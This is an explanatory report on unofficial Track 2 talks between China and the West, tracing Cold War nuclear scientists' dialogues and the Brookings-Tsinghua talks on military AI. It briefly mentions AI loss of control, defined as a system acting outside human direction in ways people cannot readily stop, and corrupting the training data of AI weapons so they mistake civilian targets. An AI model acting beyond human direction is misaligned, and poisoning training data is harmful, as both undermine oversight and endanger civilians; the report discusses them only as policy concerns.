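# Unofficial channels between China and the West and their part in official AI talks

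## What unofficial channels are and how they reach governments

Unofficial channels between China and Western countries are regular contacts outside government. They include private meetings of experts and former officials, exchanges between universities, and software projects with contributors in many countries. American and Chinese experts were discussing military AI by about 2018, some six years before their governments held a first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a standing forum, the China-US AI Dialogue, and on a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. People who took part in the unofficial talks often say they helped make the official ones possible. Documents support some of that claim, but some rests only on the participants' word. Telling which is which requires knowing how the unofficial talks work and how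 they could affect what a government does.

### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials take part, usually in a private capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to study and support peacemaking, uses the same categories in a 2019 primer and adds that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries the official weight of a meeting between governments.

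Joseph Montville, a US foreign service officer, first used the term "track two diplomacy" in print in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article. He recalls in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* that he wrote it with the psychiatrist William D. Davidson. The article dealt mostly with the psychology of violent conflict, and it defined track two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" based on the assumption that adversaries can respond to good will and reasonableness. By 1987, according to Montville in *Track Two Diplomacy*, he had a more exact definition. In this version, track two helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, and it is "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments.

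Many of Montville's colleagues thought such talks irrelevant or a nuisance. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, traces official suspicion of private go-betweens back to the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for an American to deal with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Jones, a former official who now runs talks between Indians and Pakistanis, thinks the word "diplomacy" was an unfortunate choice because the participants represent nobody. George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, had the same worry while in office. In his foreword to the book, he remembers having the State Department tell a foreign government, more than once, that Washington had nothing to do with a Track 2 initiative. He changed his mind after he left office and joined a few.

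People use the labels loosely. Johnny Walsh, one of the USIP experts, points out that long-standing kinds of academic exchange are now often called Track 2, so a growing count of "Track 2 dialogues" may partly reflect relabelling. The label also doesn't indicate whom visitors meet outside the dialogue. In June 2025, for example, China's vice-president received the American delegation to a "Track Two High-Level Dialogue", according to Global Times' *Chinese VP Han Zheng meets US delegation* (2025).

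### Inside a Track 2 meeting

A fairly typical example took place in Beijing on 28-31 October 2025. The organisers were the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit that has worked on exchanges with China since the early 1970s, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund. It was their eighth round of talks on the digital economy. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans, among them an insurance executive, a technology lobbyist, a China consultant and a Stanford scholar. The larger Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association, the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits and two specialists in AI governance from Tsinghua University. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) gives the usual size of such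 groups as 15 to 20 people, so this one was fairly large.

The choice of funder matters because a funder's reputation affects how people see the talks. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, recommend foundations with no strong tie to a political party and no known hawkish or dovish line on the countries involved. As a warning, they cite the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear arms, which lost credibility in the United States because much of the money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics thought too friendly to communism. Advice differs on whom to invite. Shultz wanted people others will listen to when they come home with unwelcome ideas, which favours retired leaders. Guest and colleagues wanted mostly technical people who would work on a problem together and leave negotiation aside. They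 also suggest meeting in a country on decent terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

The talks are off the record, often under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly this way and feel no pressure to reach a consensus that would become public. The rule also makes it harder to trace an idea to its source later. Usually the only witnesses are the participants, who have reason to think the talks were useful.

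These meetings vary a good deal. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a separate series, on military AI, in unusual detail. In one exercise, the participants played two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon had killed a pilot from the other, and its owners had to convince the other side that an algorithm had erred and nobody had meant to kill, but they could not. A former senior US official who took part said the exercise showed the Chinese participants that general principles would not be enough, and the group moved on to standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level", possibly as a joke, and asked whether that would mean one dead American.

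Some groups publish nothing, but the Beijing group issued a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which names the delegates but does not attribute views to individuals. The delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. They also wanted official talks on AI safety, focused on testing methods that work across both countries, and a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop.

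Participants in unofficial talks also brief their governments. The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, both invited official observers to their talks and sent summary reports to government departments.

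### The institutions

The American conveners are mostly private organizations: non-profits such as the National Committee, think tanks such as Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and universities. They have no formal role in government and get their access through former officials. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, was about to become president of the National Committee when NPR interviewed her in September 2026.

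Chinese institutions are much closer to the state, though some are closer than others. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, sorts them into three kinds. Official think tanks are units of the government or the Communist Party, led by Party secretaries who hold bureaucratic rank. The China Institute of International Studies, for example, belongs to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and recruits its leaders from former ambassadors. Semi-official think tanks belong to universities or other public organisations. They choose more of their own research, but the parent institution supervises them. At Renmin University in Beijing, for instance, the Party committee can veto the activities of the university's Chongyang Institute. Civil think tanks have no public parent, but they must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and find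 an official sponsor, which reviews their seminars, staffing and foreign exchanges. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its registration.

The Center for China and Globalization, the best-known civil think tank in international meetings, calls itself independent. MERICS advises caution about this claim, citing past links between the center's founder and an association under the Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party. The center has responded that it is neither a government nor a Party body.

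Chinese scholars face tighter approval rules for travel and foreign contacts, and the authorities expect them to keep to official positions abroad. MERICS reports that many of them complain about this, since reciting talking points persuades nobody. When a Chinese expert does depart from the official line, there are at least three possible explanations. The expert may mean it and be taking a risk, the authorities may tolerate it because it is useful, or they may have arranged it. American participants can rarely tell which explanation is right. However, an expert with close ties to a ministry is better placed to carry a message back to it, which may be worth some loss of candour in Track 2 talks.

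### Routes into government

Specialists use "transfer" to mean passing a dialogue's results to the people it should influence. Jones (2026), in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements*, finds that Track 2 rarely leads directly to an official agreement. More often, it opens contact where none existed or gives the parties room to consider new ideas. Claims of influence therefore tend to be vague. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without earlier Track 2 dialogues, which had made officials comfortable with the subject. The claim is plausible, but the participant pointed to no document or official that would confirm it, and different routes to influence need different kinds of evidence.

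Governments can use unofficial talks to test an idea without officially proposing it. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away from whatever the experts devise. The clearest example concerns military talks rather than AI. China and the United States stopped their military-to-military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told NPR that her side "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of resumed talks, then took them back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Beran's account is good evidence because it comes from the official who used the channel and describes each step. However, it is one side's memory, from someone about to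 lead an organisation that runs such dialogues. A matching Chinese account or a dated memo would strengthen it.

A shared vocabulary takes longer to develop and is harder to credit to anyone. The Beijing group noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and does not correspond exactly to what Americans mean by AI security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. A finished glossary proves that its writers agreed, but not that it reached governments. Evidence of that would be an official text that uses a term in the agreed sense where earlier official texts had not, or a negotiator's statement that the glossary was considered in the talks.

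To judge whether a draft text influenced an official agreement, one has to look for specific similarities between them. In October 2025 the Beijing group urged the two governments to begin talks on AI safety. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) records that the governments agreed to do so eleven months later. This is very weak evidence of the group's influence, because the two governments had already tried such talks in 2024 and almost anyone could have made a general call for dialogue. If an official agreement had included the group's ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres, in similar words, coincidence would be a less likely explanation, though one would still have to check whether officials had given the experts the idea.

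Briefings are the easiest route to document, but perhaps also the easiest to overrate. Former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, in the words of the anonymous participant, and Edelman says officials have little time to write 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. A diary entry can show that a briefing took place, but any effect appears only later, in an instruction, a revised position or a question that officials put to the other side. In China, a senior leader's written comment on a report, called a *pishi*, is close to a record that the report reached them, but outsiders can seldom see one. Choosing whom to brief is also a problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from June 2026, argues that neither government has arrangements that join technical testing of AI models to national-security authority and diplomatic coordination,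 so a good briefing may go no further than the office that received it.

Finally, participants sometimes take office. Susan Shirk, an American political scientist, founded a Track 2 dialogue on North-East Asian security in 1993 and became deputy assistant secretary of state for the region later that decade. In China, people move between think tanks and ministries in both directions. Attendance lists and appointments are often public, but they don't prove that a dialogue influenced government, because people are invited and appointed for the same expertise. Proving influence requires evidence, from the person or the files, that links a decision they made in office to something they learned in the dialogue.

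### Exchange and open-source work

University exchange and open-source software also connect the two countries. Track 2 organisers choose participants partly for their access to government and expect them to report back, but nobody gives that task to a doctoral student who moves from Beijing to Pittsburgh or a programmer who fixes a fault in a shared code library. These people pass on knowledge and sometimes form acquaintances that prove useful years later. The same person may combine several of these activities on one trip. Nearly all the American think-tank researchers interviewed for a Hoover Institution (2019) study travelled to China for work, to lecture, do research or join Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. Showing that exchange influenced official talks would require evidence of a further step, such as a former classmate who arranged access to an official or an official who relied on a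 joint paper.

In AI the most important shared objects are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-source" in the strict sense also covers what someone would need to rebuild the model, such as its training code. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some frontier models are closed, which means customers can use them only through a paid service run by the owner.

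Organisers of AI safety talks worry that participants will reveal how to build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues advise them to set rules against sharing technical specifics and to keep the discussion conceptual. By contrast, developers who publish a model's weights deliberately share technical work with anyone who wants it, and they can do so without an invitation from the other side.

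## Scientists' talks on nuclear arms, 1957 to 2019

People who organise talks on AI often cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons at meetings outside government. Guest and colleagues, for example, name nuclear arms control as a field in which international networks of experts seem to have helped governments cooperate. Claims of influence are easier to test for these meetings than for AI talks, because historians have had decades to study them and some access to Russian archives. American scientists later held similar talks with China but achieved much less.

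### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences take their name from a village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Before the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss security policy with each other.

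The best-studied claim of influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Both superpowers were developing them in the 1960s, but a number of American scientists had concluded that ABMs would make both countries less safe. A country whose enemy had a good defence would build more warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles the other side had left after being hit. Many of the Soviet scientists would have found this reasoning unfamiliar, since their own military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

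In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each against ballistic missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, a history that draws on Russian archives and interviews, argues that the scientists helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept the treaty. His argument requires that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones, that the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders, and that the leaders acted on the advice, and the evidence is weaker at each step.

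There is good evidence that the Americans changed some minds. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that in 1964 they told two senior Soviet scientists that ABMs would not stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic later in the year. Two Americans who met him before and after put the change down to informal meetings in between, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which checks Evangelista's account step by step. After President Reagan announced a new missile-defence programme in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that they recalled American physicists convincing senior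 Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and counterproductive. The writers wanted American help against the new programme, so they had some reason to overstate the Americans' earlier influence.

The argument's path from the scientists to the Kremlin is harder to trace. Some Soviet participants could reach Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and members of the government's arms control commission, either directly or through superiors whom the leaders respected, but historians have found very little evidence that anyone raised missile defence with them directly. Soviet secrecy may explain the lack of evidence. The leaders did hear of at least one disagreement, at a 1967 conference where a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against them. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament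 Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who Evangelista suggests could have reported directly to the leadership. The Soviet government had hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and watched its delegates closely, and it probably learned the American case against ABMs in the process.

Soviet officials defended the ABM limits with the scientists' reasoning, in public and in private talks with the Americans. But they may have borrowed American language to make negotiating easier, and American officials were making the same case to them directly. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control success with Washington. Soviet ABM projects were going badly, and if his advisers had already dismissed the technology, he gave up very little by signing. Evangelista thinks enough optimism about ABMs remained in Moscow for the scientists'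 warnings to matter. Rani considers the two accounts about equally likely, which makes the chance that the scientists were decisive no better than even, yet still calls the treaty a "big win" for Track 2. Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, since Soviet warhead numbers kept rising quickly after 1972. The treaty's main value, in Rani's view, was the better relations and further negotiations that followed.

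Participants have claimed far more. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to his academy on the movement's first 15 years. The draft, quoted in slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Millionshchikov was reporting on his own movement, so the draft is useful evidence of what he believed, or wanted his superiors to believe, but not a reliable assessment of Pugwash's effects.

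Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues more broadly that a community of American experts worked out the theory of nuclear arms control, which then spread to other countries. If so, Pugwash mattered mainly because it brought an existing idea to people who would otherwise have seen it only in American journals. This fits the ABM case, where the Americans had formed their argument before they arrived and Rani found no sign that the meetings produced new policy ideas.

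### Seismic stations near the test sites

In 1963 the superpowers banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to detect violations. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle a test by a factor of 300 if it set off the bomb in a huge, deep cavern. The Soviet government was deeply suspicious of the large yearly quota of on-site inspections that Washington wanted.

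The waves from a small explosion can disappear in those from an earthquake, but seismologists had a partial answer because the two differ in frequency. On 14 September 1979, a Norwegian station recorded a distant earthquake and, about a minute later, a Soviet test of only half a kiloton. The recording shows only the earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test appears as a tall spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Instruments near a test site pick up these higher frequencies best, but no government had allowed its rival to put any there.

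von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, describe how scientists managed it. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests, though Reagan declined to join him. That autumn Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that scientists build their own laboratory to detect explosions, with private money and without anyone's permission. In practice they needed a good deal of permission. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run stations around the test sites at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and in Nevada. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed. The NRDC's chairman used his contacts in the Reagan administration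 to speed up the export of the seismometers.

The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations. They first measured background noise on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site, and later put permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later. The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under each site carried seismic waves, which must be known to estimate the size of a test from a distant recording. The stations recorded no Soviet nuclear tests in 1986 because Gorbachev's moratorium was still in force, so they did not settle the argument about caverns. They did show that Moscow would accept American instruments and scientists near its main test site, which sceptics of verification had good reason to doubt.

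The political effect is easiest to see in Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had been at the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed it in August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived. The Senate took another six years to support a halt. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required negotiations on a full ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but von Hippel and his two colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has kept to it since 1998. All three took part in the events they describe. Their account of the House vote is convincing because it names the aide, the workshop and the bill. The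 link to the 1992 law is much weaker, since by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had many other reasons to stop testing.

Velikhov later used the same method on other disputes. In 1987 he took members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that Washington said broke the ABM Treaty. In July 1989 he borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day so that scientists could test ways of detecting nuclear warheads at sea. US negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspection. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector picked up the cruiser's warheads from as far as 70 metres away.

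The clearest case of a private meeting leading to a government agreement began at a workshop in Washington in October 1991. Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written about uranium markets, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Neff then published the idea in the *New York Times*. Mikhailov soon became Russia's atomic energy minister, and officials in the Clinton administration took up the proposal. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads between 1993 and 2013, supplying about half the fuel that American reactors used. The sales earned Russia about $17 billion, which mattered a great deal while its economy was collapsing.

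### Weapons scientists from China and the United States

Nuclear contacts with China grew out of ordinary physics research. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces one of them to Copenhagen in 1964, where Ray Nix and Yang Fujia were young researchers in the same group. Nix soon joined the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Yang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, visited it with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Few people knew that Yang also had ties to China's weapons programme. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, who had just retired as the laboratory's director, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew was the first visitor from the West to see the site. He asked for rock samples and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse, because his former colleagues wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic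 waves.

In 1988, the US National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members had already been meeting Soviet scientists, began regular talks with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The Chinese group worked from an institute in Beijing that also does research on warhead design, so the Americans were talking to people who understood the weapons.

The US government then tried to connect the weapons laboratories themselves. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, dates this to July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up the contacts. Scientists from the two sides worked on technical ways to implement and verify arms control treaties. The exchanges lasted only until 1998. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American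 nuclear secrets, and its 1999 report suggested that the laboratories' scientists had been meeting without proper controls. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* defends the exchanges, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the start and that the benefits were only beginning to appear. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000, but that did not revive the programme. In Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), an expert still argued for its return, starting with the less sensitive work.

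The affair also hurt later talks. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, recalls Americans proposing small cooperative steps to build confidence from the bottom up. Chinese experts answered that confidence has to come from the leaders first. They cited the laboratory exchanges as proof, since Congress had called their scientists spies after what the experts saw as good-faith cooperation.

The talks between the academies' committee and the Chinese scientists survived, and in 2008 they produced a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms. According to the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), it drew on 20 years of joint discussions. The committees planned to translate all the terms but define only about 100, because defining a term meant agreeing on what each country assumed when it used the word. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts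 later took the same approach to AI. In 2015 the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented an official glossary to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Academies say on their project page that the scientists' work led to it. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, says only that the five governments, under Chinese leadership, made "a similar effort". Some influence is likely, since the United States and China took part in both glossaries, the subject was the same and China led the official one, but the National Academies are not a neutral source on the effects of their own project.

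### The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue

From 2004 the Pentagon paid for a larger set of talks. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. Over 15 years the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The main Chinese partners were two think tanks, one with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other to the Foreign Ministry.

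Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, report that American and Chinese participants needed four or five years to understand each other's basic concepts. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race, but Chinese participants took it to cover the whole relationship and wondered whether Washington was asking China to stop rising.

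The talks then became franker. In 2008 the Americans learned that China had held a high-level review of its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and had decided to keep the promise and improve the quality of its forces. Officers of China's nuclear missile force, who had stayed away at first, began to sit along the back wall and later moved to the table and gave papers. The Chinese repeatedly asked whether the United States accepted that each country was vulnerable to the other's missiles. Senior American participants conceded that this was an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so to Congress or to allies such as Japan. Serving officials could hardly have said this in a formal meeting.

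Roberts, who ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, helped to organise the dialogue for a time and attended most of the meetings. He judges it a success that exceeded expectations, but admits that nobody defined its objectives at the start. He says it corrected misperceptions, trained younger experts, helped new officials learn the subject quickly and let the Americans try out a few ideas. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general who wrote a chapter of the same volume, adds that the American team stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though it still doubted that the policy would hold in an extreme crisis. But Roberts also writes that US policy "has not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings". For example, American officials kept assuring China that missile defences were not aimed at it long after Chinese experts had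 explained why they found this unconvincing. Santoro, who co-organised the later meetings, thinks nobody can tell whether the dialogue moved the governments any closer to official talks.

Some of what the Americans learned also went out of date. Chinese participants, who did not control their government's policy, had assured them that China would not seek nuclear parity with the United States. By 2021 there was public evidence of a rapid build-up, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030. Even 1,000 would be far fewer than the United States has, so the assurance was not necessarily false.

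### Why the dialogue never became official

The Americans wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks on nuclear weapons, and several times such talks seemed close. In 2006 Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to hold them. Defence officials held one seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008, but China postponed the next after an American arms sale to Taiwan. The Obama administration then issued a new invitation and waited years for an answer. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, in California, in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would advise their government to accept. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Pacific Forum's report on the February 2015 meeting, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". Beijing still refused. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". Roberts concludes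 that the Communist Party had rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its own experts.

Chinese officials had understandable reasons to be wary of official talks. They expected the Americans to press for details of China's forces, and they believed that secrecy protected an arsenal much smaller than the American one. They also did not want nuclear weapons to be central to the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. Unofficial talks let them hear American thinking and explain their own without these risks. In time, Chinese participants began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well.

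Washington warned that it would not accept this arrangement forever. It had already offered China a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review only through official channels, and China had declined. The dialogue then weakened. China did not host the Beijing meeting in 2018 or 2019, and no missile-force officers came to Hawaii in May 2019. The Pentagon agency withdrew its funding that year and formally ended the series in March 2020. American accounts stress Beijing's refusals and the falling rank of its delegates. Yao blames the wider collapse in relations under the Trump administration, and mentions US sanctions on a PLA department, visa problems and harassment of Chinese participants at American airports. These accounts are compatible, since participants who have trouble entering the country are less likely to return.

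### What made the difference

Rani concludes from the Pugwash case that unofficial talks work best when participants have good access to leaders, meet often enough to trust each other, and propose something the leaders already have other reasons to want. The dialogue with China had the access and the trust, but leaders in Beijing did not want official talks. Brezhnev, by contrast, was looking for an arms control agreement and Gorbachev for a test ban, so Soviet scientists could offer them a reason or a method for something they were already considering. The leaders' existing interest also makes it hard to prove that the talks succeeded, because leaders who already want an agreement may well reach one without help. Pugwash is also famous partly because people think it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such talks succeed.

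After Reagan rejected a moratorium, the seismologists could still turn to Congress, which had the power to impose one and eventually did. Chinese experts had no comparable alternative once the Party leadership had turned them down.

A specific task also seems to help. The seismologists had instruments to install, and Neff had a proposal that a minister could accept. In the nuclear dialogue with China, Santoro says, the two sides spent most of their time explaining their positions and rarely worked on solutions outside occasional exercises. But technical work needs political protection at home. The laboratory exchanges were the most practical contacts with China, and fear of espionage ended them within a few years.

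The talks with China also raise doubts about whether unofficial contact leads to official contact. American officials thought that the unofficial channel had made it easier for Beijing to refuse official talks, and they ended it partly to show that their warnings were serious. Chinese participants told Roberts in 2020 that the Americans had given up a useful channel over an unrealistic demand. In December 2022, Santoro was still calling for official nuclear talks to begin.

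## The Brookings-Tsinghua talks on military AI, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the Pentagon stopped paying for the nuclear dialogue with China. In October of that year, American and Chinese security experts met in Beijing to discuss the military use of AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) organised the meeting, and they had held 14 rounds of talks by February 2026.

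### Origins and organisation

Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins at a public session recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, many people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, partly because the computer program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Meserole worried that each country would build up its military AI in response to the other, with no channel through which to explain itself. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Tsinghua hosted a conference in July 2019 with a session on AI governance. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue.

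Fu, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, led the Chinese side. John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American side. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the talks. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, speaks at some of the meetings and campaigns for a rule of "no harm to citizens" in war, a cause that does not obviously favour either government.

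Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, report that the first round was in Beijing. The second was in Munich in February 2020, and the pandemic forced the third online. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the venues as neutral countries, which is roughly right for the later rounds, although several were in Munich and Germany is an American ally. According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst.

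Both organisers call the dialogue Track 2, although the official observers they invited brought it closer to Track 1.5. The participants still spoke only for themselves, which makes the difference less important.

### Weapons and nuclear decisions

The teams kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen published their accounts of the first three rounds. The agenda had four parts:

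- whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI weapons
- how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation
- what data militaries should be allowed to train such weapons on
- what part the two countries should play in setting international rules

Under the third heading, the teams discussed whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. Corrupted data might cause a weapon to mistake civilian targets for military ones.

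Both teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the law of war, especially the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain). They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control". Both points were fairly easy to accept, since both governments already recognised the law of war and each could decide for itself what was appropriate. Fu thought a complete ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves was unachievable. The Chinese team instead proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what humans must do at each level.

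Meserole thinks some of the most useful early work was a set of memos in which each side explained how it thought AI could fail. If American planners believe China does not understand how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to deploy them early and will be tempted to cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew about the problems, which weakened the case for rushing. Meserole says the participants could then argue against people who wanted to deploy quickly, but gives no example of anyone they persuaded. The memos also could not show whether the two militaries were as careful as the experts.

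There were few real cases of AI weapons failing, so the teams invented some. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, began with short written scenarios and was surprised that the participants were ready to discuss nuclear weapons in the first set. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. When the teams met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side. Other scenarios covered autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and AI models that advise commanders in battle. The two teams took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices because each team tended to write about what it feared most.

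Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, remembered that nearly all the players kept returning to the need for human control, because nobody knew what would happen once AI was involved. Agreeing on this is easier in a game than in a war, when waiting for a human decision might mean losing a ship. Still, by early 2024 the teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi endorsed that November.

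### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they were using the same words for different things, and set up a working group on terminology. Xiao says the official glossary of nuclear terms by the five recognised nuclear powers encouraged them. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". That August, each team published its own definitions of these and about 20 other terms.

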